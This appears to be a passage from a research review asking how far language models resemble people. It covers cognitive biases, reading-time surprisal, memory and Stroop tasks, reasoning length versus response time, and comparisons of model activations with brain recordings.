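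Writing out the working cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 still got 88% right when told to give the shortest possible answer. Another possible explanation is practice on similar problems. After 30 solved examples, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 0% to 78% on questions like the one about the rice cooker, which can all be solved by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result. OpenAI has published too little about ChatGPT's training to establish how much of this practice it included.

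In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tried to find out what triggers the error. When they removed the "more than" phrase, GPT-3 answered every question correctly. This fits the idea that the phrase misleads models as it misleads people. But without the phrase, subtraction gives the right answer, so a model that always subtracted would also have answered every question correctly.

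The same rise and fall appeared in questions that need no arithmetic. When asked where on their bodies whales have their gills, GPT-3 placed them on the sides of the head, just behind the blowholes. It accepted the false assumption in 72% of such questions, even though Hagendorff and colleagues confirmed separately that it had the relevant knowledge. GPT-4 identified the false assumption in 88% of them.

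### Choices under risk and beliefs about probability

Economists distinguish biases in what people want from biases in what they believe. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models for both, using six classic questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. They put each question 100 times to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, none of which was a reasoning model.

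One of the questions about preferences comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In one version, you receive $1,000 and must choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Most people take the certain $500. In the other version, you receive $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people then gamble. Both versions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, only the final amounts and their probabilities count, so describing the outcomes as gains or losses should make no difference.

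The table shows how often the four most advanced models' answers were irrational in the same way as most people's, for twelve of the sixteen questions.

| Human tendency | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferences** | | | | |
| Avoiding risk with gains, taking it with losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Weighing losses more heavily than equal gains | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
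| Overweighting small probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Judging linked choices one at a time | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Avoiding bets with unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Being less patient when a reward is immediate | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| **Beliefs** | | | | |
| Rating two things together as likelier than one of them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expecting luck to even out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
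| Ignoring how common something is | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Choosing the wrong cards in the Wason task | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| Being swayed by an irrelevant number | 0% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Being too sure of an estimate | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The models often gave human-like answers to questions about preferences, and all except Llama gave mostly rational answers to questions about beliefs. As models improved, their preference answers became more human-like and their belief answers became more rational. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, while its successor, Claude 3 Opus, did so on four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on all ten.

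The answers to questions about preferences may not be mistakes. Someone can dislike unknown odds, which expected utility theory doesn't allow for, without miscalculating anything. Questions about beliefs usually have a correct answer, and a more capable model is more likely to find it. Developers may also want human-like answers about preferences, and Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings encourages such answers.

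The good results on beliefs may partly reflect how famous the questions are. One is the type of problem in which people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Many then judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No model in Bini and colleagues' table makes this mistake. But *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that GPT-3 made it when Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested it, and cites a 2026 experiment in which GPT-5, a much stronger model, made it in 18.8% of judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

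GPT-5 probably did worse than the older models because the questions were different and the older models had learned the answer to the famous one, not because it is worse at probability. There is a similar contrast on the Wason task. GPT-4 solved the classic version in all 100 attempts, while the reasoning models that Abe and colleagues tested solved between 40% and 70% of problems with newly written arbitrary rules when given no examples. The models and problems differ, so neither comparison is conclusive, but both suggest that famous questions make models look more rational than they are.

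One of Bini and colleagues' experiments avoids this problem by using newly generated data. A model sees a chart of 40 values and forecasts the next ones. A program generates the values by the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where μ is a constant (zero here), ε is random noise and ρ sets how much of each value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0, the last value is no guide to the next, and if ρ is 1, it is the best available forecast. People forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, so they expect recent highs and lows to last too long. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro used roughly the right ρ when forecasting one step ahead, while three smaller models made the human mistake. Greater capability therefore did reduce this bias on data that no model could have memorised. But the three large models also made the mistake when forecasting five steps ahead, and people's long-range forecasts are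 likewise more biased than their short-range ones.

Telling the models more about the rule behind the values made their forecasts more biased, whereas it had not changed people's forecasts. On the gambling questions, Bini and colleagues tried to help models by giving them a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and telling them to avoid the mistakes it described. The share of rational answers was about 29 percentage points lower than when the models were simply told to think like rational investors. The summary may have made the human choices it described more likely, despite the instruction to avoid them.

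Models can also show a stronger form of a human tendency. The review *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that models discount future rewards more steeply than people do but choose more consistently between gambles.

### Mistakes that people seldom make

Some model errors are better explained by how models learn than by a similarity to human reasoning. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu". Moving each letter back decodes the message, and this works equally well for a sensible sentence and a string of unrelated words. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

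Researchers predicted from the training objective that language models would lean towards probable text, even when a task has a single correct answer that doesn't depend on probability. The prediction held across eleven tasks for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It also fits GPT-4's tendency to miscount letters when the correct total was an uncommon number. People who guess ahead while reading can also misread an unlikely word, but somebody who decodes a sentence letter by letter has no reason to do much worse when the sentence is odd.

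OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released in 2024, was still more accurate when the correct output was probable text, despite being trained to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports this effect on all four of its tasks, which include ciphers and reversing a list of words. o1 also wrote more reasoning before answering when the output was improbable.

Models and people also differ when the rules of a familiar puzzle change. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "ijk" should change to "ijl", because the last letter moves on by one. If the alphabet instead begins x, y, l, k, w, then "xyl" changes to "xyk", and "ylk" should change to "ylw". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported in 2024 that people coped well with reordered alphabets like this, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dropped sharply. Other researchers replied that GPT-4 did about as well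 as people when it could run computer code to keep track of the order. The models may therefore have failed at counting through an unfamiliar list rather than at seeing the analogy. None of the three was a reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence about models that can write out the new order and work through it.

Ullman's transparent popcorn bag is another such case. A small change to a well-known story changed the right answer, but GPT-3.5 often gave the original answer. As with the alphabets, added help removed many of the errors, though people seldom need it.

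### Which biases remain in newer models?

Mistakes have faded most on problems that a model can solve by working through the steps, such as short syllogisms and the price of a rice cooker. Anchoring has faded less. In the classic demonstration, Kahneman and Tversky spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The typical estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65. A person or model that doesn't know the answer can't work it out step by step.

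Studies disagree about whether anchoring weakens as models improve. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites two that found less of it in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations. A third found that it persisted in stronger GPT models, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model to ignore the anchor. Moving an estimate towards the anchor is sensible if the number comes from a reliable source, but not if it comes from a random generator.

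Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that human-like reasoning mistakes persist in newer models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models that could search for information, and anchoring shifted the results of all ten. The strongest models did not consistently resist it. On the study's measure, the shift was 9.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 26.0 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 21.3 for the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol it was 45.5.

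The same experiments showed a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to stick with something because of what one has already put into it. The effect was smaller than anchoring but appeared in six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and was largest in Opus 5.

Recent models also show some biases that run opposite to people's. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) examined six biases in seven models released since 2025. All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as people, but they all leaned the opposite way on four of the other five biases. The evidence for a reversal is strongest for framing, where a change of description that pushes people towards one choice pushed the models towards the other. The size of these reversals is uncertain because each bias was tested with only five questions, but all seven models are unlikely to agree on the direction just because of which questions happened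 to be chosen.

This seems to conflict with Bini and colleagues' finding that preferences became more human-like as models improved, since their question about gains and losses also tests framing. Their models were all released by 2024, so later training may have reversed the trend, or the conflict may come from differences between the two sets of questions. A reversed bias is still a bias, because the wording changes the answer when it shouldn't. Researchers who test only for the human version could miss the reversed one or mistake it for rationality.

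## Do models share human patterns of reading difficulty, memory and thinking time?

Language models share some of these patterns. The probabilities a language model gives to words help predict how long people spend reading them, and reasoning models tend to write more before answering problems that take people longer. But the strongest models now predict reading times worse than weaker ones, and they repeat lists and stories almost perfectly, whereas people forget much of them.

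How long people or models take, and what they forget, can help distinguish between different procedures that produce the same answers. Someone adding a column of figures by hand and someone using a spreadsheet may both get the right total, but only the person adding by hand takes noticeably longer as the column grows. Wu and colleagues left response times out of CogGym, so the evidence comes from separate studies of reading, memory and problem-solving.

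### Surprisal and reading time

People read predictable words faster. To test whether a model's predictions resemble a reader's, researchers convert the probability that the model gives each word into its surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the word is:

surprisal(wₜ) = −log₂ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where wₜ is the word at position t and P is its probability given all the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, because 1/8 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2. A word that the model treats as certain carries none.

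*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) cites large-scale evidence that reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability. Halving the probability therefore adds about the same delay whether it falls from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/64 to 1/128.

Researchers measure reading time in two main ways. In self-paced reading, participants press a key to reveal each word, and the time between presses is the reading time. In eye tracking, a camera records how long the eyes rest on each word. A statistical model then predicts these times from baseline factors such as word length, and a second one adds surprisal. The gain from adding it is

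ΔLL = ln L(with surprisal) − ln L(without surprisal),

where L is the probability that each statistical model gives to the observed reading times. A language model with a larger gain fits human reading better.

Before language models, psychologists mostly estimated how predictable a word was by asking people to complete sentences such as "I purchased a ...". This works for "banana", but hardly anyone would answer "cassowary". By Oh and Linzen's estimate, reliably comparing two words that unlikely would take many millions of participants. A language model gives both words a probability at once.

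### Why better predictors became worse guides to reading

In studies from before about 2022, models that predicted the next word more accurately also fitted reading times better. Later studies, which used larger models trained on much more text, found the opposite. In a single analysis of models that differ in size and amount of training, Oh and Linzen show that the fit to reading times first rises and then falls as prediction improves. The same pattern appears for stories that people read at their own pace and for newspaper editorials read while a camera tracked their eyes.

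Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found in 2023 that language models' estimates of how surprising each word is predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion words, whereas an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by age 12.

In another 2023 paper, Oh and Schuler looked for the words behind the larger models' poorer fit and found that names were among the main ones. For example, in the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", a model that stored this fact during training gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers never knew it or have forgotten it, so the word slows them down. The models' surprisal was too low on names like this, and the mismatch was greater for larger models.

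Oh and Linzen argue that the models remember both their training data and the text they are currently processing too well. As evidence for the claim about training data, they cite an experiment in which some training on biology and physics textbooks improved a model's fit to readers who knew those subjects, but too much training made the fit worse.

Models and people also differ in how they use earlier words in the same text. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predict the repeated words less well, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. People struggle with "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", partly because they have to work out which animal did the eating. The models' probabilities don't reflect how much readers slow down at "ate".

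Some sentences mislead readers. In "The old man the boat", most people first read "old man" as a phrase and then have to start again, because "man" is the verb. Surprisal, which measures how unpredictable each word is to a model, predicts only mild difficulty, less than people have. Oh and Linzen suggest that a model's memory may let it keep several readings of the sentence open at once. But people may also do extra work to repair a misreading, which surprisal would not capture. Linzen's earlier work with Marten van Schijndel found that prediction alone does not explain how severe the difficulty is. If repair is the cause, making the model more forgetful would not remove the mismatch.

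Experiments that restrict models' memory give mixed results. In several, models predicted reading times better when they could use only a few recent words or gave recent words more weight. However, Abishek Thamma and Micha Heilbron found in 2025 that a human-like fading memory helped models learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation preliminary. Most of it comes from ordinary texts, which were not designed to vary how much a reader must know or remember.

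Their main proposal is to train models on roughly as much language as a person encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, already limits training to 100 million words, about 40% of which come from speech to children or text written for children. Models can learn a lot about language from that amount, but nobody has yet established whether training on so few words also removes their superhuman memory.

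Oh and Linzen also want to change what training rewards. Ordinary training rewards only the word that came next, but a reader who doesn't know where Presley was born may still half expect any of several cities. Giving partial credit for similar words would spread the model's probabilities in the same way. Other options are to erase facts from the model that most readers don't know, or to use recurrent networks, which must compress all earlier text into a fixed-size representation. To test these changes, Oh and Linzen call for reading experiments that also ask participants what they already knew.

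These changes would mostly make a model worse at predicting text. Companies that sell language models have little reason to adopt them, so the mismatch with human reading will probably persist in commercial systems.

### Memory for lists and stories

Digit span is the longest list of digits that someone can repeat without a mistake. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, this test and nine other memory tasks. People averaged 6.88 digits, while every model repeated lists of 20 perfectly. The models also scored nearly perfectly on the other nine tasks, including the n-back task that most of Hou and colleagues' models did badly on. As in the 2-back task, the models had an advantage because their prompts still contained the material that people had to remember.

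Telling the models to act like human participants made no difference to their digit spans, and reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few. Wang and colleagues had more success with a program that restricts what a model can keep. The model reads the material, writes up to four short notes, and then must answer from the notes alone. Four is a common estimate of how many chunks of information people can hold in mind at once.

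To compare models with people, Wang and colleagues rescale the scores on each task to run from 0 to 1 and compute

humanlikeness = 1 − W,

where W is the average distance by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. If digit spans can run from 0 to 20, a model that always scores 20 is (20 − 6.88)/20 = 0.66 away from people, so its humanlikeness is 0.34. The four notes raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, by 0.61, which on this scale would make it about 0.95.

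The four notes reproduced how much people forget, but the models still made different mistakes from people. When people got a list wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models that had only the reminder about human memory. Those models typically repeated the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Models with the four notes often stopped early instead, giving 31034 for 31034131. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models with the reminder and 94% for models with the notes.

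GPT-5.4 answered more like people when it was shown real participants' answers, but only when those answers came from the same task. Answers from a word-recognition test did not help it imitate people on a digit-span test, although both test working memory. This suggests that GPT-5.4 picked up the pattern of mistakes in the examples rather than applying a general limit on memory.

A model that forgets as people do could help teachers choose materials. Wang and colleagues tested this with short biographies that 100 people read and then answered questions about. The best model picked the more memorable of two texts less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

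Repetition also affects people and models differently. In CogBattery's word-learning test, Hou and colleagues found that people recalled 7.2 of 16 words on the first attempt and about 1.5 more with each further attempt. The models recalled 13.5 words at first and slightly fewer on later attempts, even though they had room to improve.

People usually remember the first and last items on a list best. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) found no such effect with lists of 12 words, but the model it tested recognised every word, so its accuracy could not vary with position. Longer texts are a harder test. Wang and colleagues cite *Lost in the Middle* (2024), which reported that models can fail to retrieve information from long prompts, especially, as its title suggests, information in the middle.

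Models share one well-known memory error with people, but make it less often. A standard word list for testing this, reproduced in *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), includes "mad", "fear", "hate", "rage" and "fury" but not "anger", which people often remember seeing anyway. In Hou and colleagues' data, people wrongly recognised such words 77% of the time and models 45%. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* reports a much lower rate of 11% for models, but this was still about twice the 5% for other words that were not on the list.

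### When old information gets in the way

Proactive interference occurs when older information disrupts the recall of newer information, as when someone types last year's password. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models for this by giving them values that kept changing and asking for the latest ones. As the values grew from single words to strings such as "AppleOrangeBanana", accuracy fell towards zero for most models. Grok-3-beta did best at the longest length, with about 10% accuracy.

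People also remember longer words less well, and *Unable to Forget* treats the models' decline as a parallel. The evidence for a shared cause is weak, because a longer string also gives a model more chances to make a copying mistake. The models also seem to struggle only under heavy loads. They were almost perfect at one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, which was to track where people live as they move from city to city.

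Interference is also severe when the competing answer is in the model's input. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the Stroop task (naming a word's ink colour) as images of up to 40 words. Their study, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026.

In Stroop tests where no word matched its ink colour, GPT-4o was right 91% of the time with five words, 57% with ten, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76% of the time with 20 words but only 24% with 40. People stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. When lists mixed matching and mismatched words, the models' accuracy on the mismatched words dropped to nearly zero, according to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*.

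The models named colours almost perfectly when strings of the letter X replaced the words, and they read the words correctly even in long lists, so poor vision does not explain the failures. They failed only when word and colour conflicted, and they then tended to give the word instead of the colour. Hou and colleagues saw the same kind of error in their text version, where models answered with the word on 38% of conflicting trials and people did so on 4%.

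Patel and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025, with a smaller sample, and found only slight improvements. The study includes no models from 2026.

The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, attributes the failure to the transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models. Patel and colleagues argue that it has no equivalent of human executive control, which lets people hold on to an instruction and suppress a habitual response. But training or size must also matter a good deal, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both transformers, yet one scored 22% and the other 76% on lists of 20. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists. He would not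 count this as general control, because it would depend on heavy practice at one task.

GPT-5 can also solve the task perfectly by writing and running code. Patel considers this a way of avoiding the test, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words. That is a fair objection when asking whether models control attention as people do, but it matters less for whether an AI system can complete the task.

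### Reasoning length and human response time

In the Stroop task, people mostly answer more slowly when a word conflicts with its ink colour, but still get it right. A model that answers directly cannot take longer over a conflict, because it performs about the same amount of computation for each token. Reasoning models can use more computation on a hard problem by writing a longer chain of thought.

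In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the number of tokens that reasoning models wrote before answering with people's response times on the same problems, both within and between tasks. They concluded that the amount of thinking required is similar for models and people.

A match between models and people across tasks is less informative than a match within a task. Almost any solver will spend longer on an intricate puzzle than on a simple sum, and each task supplies only one data point. To match people within a task, a model must spend more tokens on the particular items that slow people down.

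Even within a task, some items take longer to read than others. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) dealt with this problem in a study of abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for an observation. An item's length correlated with people's response times at 0.67. If length correlated equally strongly with the models' token counts, and response times and token counts had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45.

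The study therefore removed the part of both measures that length could predict and correlated what was left. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the remaining correlation was highly significant whether the study measured length in tokens or words, so reading time alone does not explain the match. Leaving out wrong answers did not significantly change the result for any model.

Users can often set how much effort a reasoning model makes. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing this setting did not change how well token counts correlated with human response times, though it tested only two models, both from the gpt-oss family. Doubling the number of tokens a model writes on every problem would also leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation can therefore show whether models and people spend relatively more effort on the same problems, but not how many tokens correspond to a minute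 of human thought.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* adds that token counts are a coarse measure of computation, because some tokens may need more processing inside the network than others.

Critics of de Varda and colleagues questioned whether a chain of thought reflects real effort or is partly a performance. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the text can track the effort of human thinking even if the text doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. This answers the objection if the aim is only to predict human effort. But because the text may not describe the model's actual steps, its length cannot establish that people use the same steps as the model.

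Different procedures can also slow down on the same problems. Quicksort and Mergesort sort lists differently, but both take longer on longer lists. The amount of work that a problem requires may therefore explain much of the match. A better test would use problems on which rival procedures should take different amounts of time. The earlier finding that o1 wrote more when the correct output was improbable text suggests one such test. If people took no longer to reverse an unlikely list of words than a likely one, o1's extra tokens would be evidence of a difficulty that people don't share.

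## Does processing inside a model resemble processing in the brain?

In some respects it does. A language model's internal activity contains information that helps predict how people's brains respond to the same text. However, simple features such as a word's position in a sentence explain much of this success in several well-known datasets. There is less evidence that models and brains use this information in the same way. In one 2026 experiment, the parts of a model whose activity most resembled brain activity were not the parts its answers depended on most.

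### How a brain comparison works

Most comparisons look at the language network, a set of areas mainly on the left side of the brain that respond strongly to sentences but much less to non-words, music or arithmetic. People read or listen to text while a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. Other studies record from electrodes on the surface of the brain.

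Researchers then give a model the same text and save the vectors that one of its layers produces. For each voxel, they look for a set of weights, w, that turns the model's vector for sentence i, xᵢ, into a prediction of the brain's response, yᵢ. The usual method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a vector of 1,600 numbers could fit the noise in a few hundred recordings.

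The researchers next use these weights to predict responses to text that they held out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the real recordings. To allow for noise, they divide by a ceiling, which they estimate by predicting one person's responses from other people's:

brain score = r(model) / r(other people).

If the model's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.2 and predictions from other people's brains correlate at 0.4, the score is 0.5.

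A high score means that the model's vectors contain information that varies with the brain's response. It does not show that the model obtained this information in the same way as the brain or uses it for the same purpose. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) see a real correspondence with the language network but do not claim a one-to-one match. According to *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth go further and argue that models and brains share useful features of language rather than a common goal such as predicting the next word.

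The fitting step also makes it harder to tell models apart. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used each of 20 vision models in turn to simulate people's judgements of images, so they knew which model had produced the data. They then fitted all 20 models to the simulated judgements. Even with millions of judgements, the model that had produced the data was the best predictor less than 80% of the time.

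### When the match forms during training

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from the Pythia family against five sets of brain recordings. The models range from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and all eight trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Their developers published copies saved during training, and the study tested 34 copies of each model.

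For the first 128 million tokens or so, the models matched the brain no better than they had before training. The match then rose sharply to a peak at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, and stayed roughly level after that. Larger models did not reliably match the brain better when every model contributed the same number of features to the prediction.

The rise in brain scores followed the models' scores on tests of grammar more closely than their scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving after the brain scores had levelled off. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that, as training goes on, models come to predict activity in the left side of the brain better than in the right, and that this difference also follows grammar more closely than the ability to use language in the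 world. But these correlations don't establish that grammar causes the match, because anything else that models learn early, such as the meanings of common words, would follow a similar curve.

The plateau may not apply to all kinds of training. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 finished models and found that the ones that understood sentences better also matched the brain better. Models post-trained to follow instructions scored higher than the versions without that training.

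AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared the models with human reading times. Early in training, models that matched the brain better also matched reading times better. This relationship faded after about 2 billion tokens, the point at which Oh and Schuler found that surprisal predicts reading times best. In the larger models, it turned negative late in training. A model can therefore keep matching the language network while its predictions become less like a reader's.

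A match with the language network is also weak evidence of similar reasoning, because people with brain damage confined to their language areas can lose much of their language but still do mathematics, reason and understand what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues leave open whether models come to resemble other brain networks as they learn to reason.

### How much do simple features explain?

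Martin Schrimpf and colleagues published the most cited of these comparisons in 2021. They tested 43 models on three datasets of brain recordings, and on one of them OpenAI's GPT2-XL predicted the recordings about as well as the noise in the data allows. Models that were better at predicting the next word also matched the recordings more closely, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

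Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same three datasets. They found that Schrimpf and colleagues had split the data at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both the fitting data and the test data. This matters because brain recordings change slowly, and responses to neighbouring sentences are similar partly for reasons unrelated to the words. To show the effect, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained no language, only information about which samples were close together in time. With random splits, it predicted the brain recordings about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three datasets.

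When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out instead, the model without language scored zero. GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero. The relationship between next-word prediction and brain score disappeared among models that take context into account.

Holding out whole passages does not remove every simple explanation. Brain responses may depend on where a word or sentence comes in a text, or on how fast the words arrive, and a language model's vectors contain this information too. Hadidi and colleagues measured how much of the language model's success such features could account for:

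Ω = 1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(model),

where each R² is the share of variation in the recordings that a set of features predicts. Suppose the language model alone predicts 4% of the variation, the simple features 3.5%, and both together 4.2%. The language model then adds 0.7 points to the simple features, so these account for 1 − 0.7/4, or about 83%, of what it predicts.

The simple features accounted for more than 80% of GPT2-XL's score on each dataset. They were position and word rate, plus, in one dataset, a fixed vector for each word that ignores its context. For an untrained copy, position and word rate alone accounted for over 98%. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) had already traced the untrained model's score on one of the datasets to sentence length and position. Schrimpf and colleagues had thought the untrained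 model did well because the transformer design is itself somewhat brain-like.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics, the trained models' scores halved, but untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. They attribute the untrained models' scores to how the networks combine words across a passage. A sentence's position in the passage is a simpler explanation, because sentences on a new topic still come in order. The untrained networks also scored higher with one way of marking word position than with another. The improvement during training probably needs a further explanation, such as knowledge of word meanings or grammar.

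In a signed review of an earlier draft, the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase agreed that researchers should not split such data at random, but he warned readers not to dismiss the whole field. He points out in *Open reviews* (2025) that many studies already hold out continuous stretches of text and many control for word rate. He adds that the three datasets are small and unusual, with only five to ten participants each. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found the relationship between next-word prediction and brain activity in much larger groups, including 100 people scanned with fMRI. Nastase works on such studies himself and calls his selection of examples biased, but Hadidi and colleagues largely agree with him. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one split its data at random. Controlling for position has been less common, however.

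Word position may also track how the brain processes meaning, so it may not be only a confound. In one of the three datasets, activity at many electrodes rises through a sentence as its meaning builds up. A feature that only counts words would predict this rise even if it came from the brain combining the words' meanings.

Other studies suggest that the match goes beyond simple features. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that only models trained on human language show the correlations with brain activity. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* compared people's brain responses to photographs with a language model's vectors for the captions. Vectors for whole captions matched the responses better than averages of the vectors for the separate words, so the relations between the words mattered. Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language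 model to produce sentences that raised or lowered activity in the language network.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. Under much stricter controls, none of 146 comparisons met the standard for alignment. This result deserves little weight because the analysis barely reproduced the effect in dispute, with only 35 of the 414 prediction tests producing a positive correlation. In one of the three main datasets, one person's brain also failed to match another's on a test that the models had to pass.

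### Does a model depend on its brain-like parts?

Even if part of a model matches brain activity, the model may not need it. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested this by switching parts off. They gave 17 language models sequences of words to complete, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the answer is "risk". The human data came from *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025), in which 25 people solved picture versions of such puzzles while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG) and a camera tracked their eyes.

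Pinier and colleagues examined attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism in each layer. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 of them. The puzzles followed eight patterns, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much the brain's responses to the two patterns differed, and how much each head's outputs differed. They considered a head more brain-like the more closely its 28 differences matched the brain's.

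They also ranked the heads by how much each one contributed to the right answer. They scrambled the pattern in a prompt, inserted one head's output from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The heads with the largest effects are called function-vector heads. A third ranking identified concept heads, which respond to the same pattern in a similar way whether the puzzle uses English words, German words or symbols.

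Pinier and colleagues then switched off more and more heads from the top of each ranking and compared the drop in accuracy with the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives averages over the 17 models.

| Heads switched off first | Largest extra loss of accuracy, compared with random heads | Share of heads off at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
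| Concept heads | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most brain-like heads | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama 3.1 70B, switching off just 125 function-vector heads cut accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. This is not very surprising, since Pinier and colleagues had selected these heads for their effect on the answer. The result for the brain-like heads is more informative. Switching them off hurt performance more than switching off random heads in 15 of the 17 models, so they had a role, but a fairly small one. How brain-like a head was barely correlated with its effect on the answer.

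Many of the brain-like heads in Llama paid most attention to the symbol that appeared only once, such as "risk" in the example. Pinier and colleagues call heads of this type novelty heads and found them in all 17 models. Their attention tended to fall where people looked, but switching them off usually did less damage than switching off random heads. The similarity to human gaze is also hard to interpret, because in five of the eight patterns the symbol that appears once is also the answer.

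The study cannot establish that AI solves problems differently from people, although ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) presents it as evidence of this. The experiment identifies which heads the models need, but not which brain activity people need. Pinier and colleagues note that their EEG measure may reflect looking, attention or difficulty as well as reasoning. If the measure mostly reflects how people inspect the puzzle, the heads that match it would be those involved in reading the puzzle, even if models and people solved it in the same way. The study also used only eight patterns, and some heads may seem unimportant because others can do the same job.

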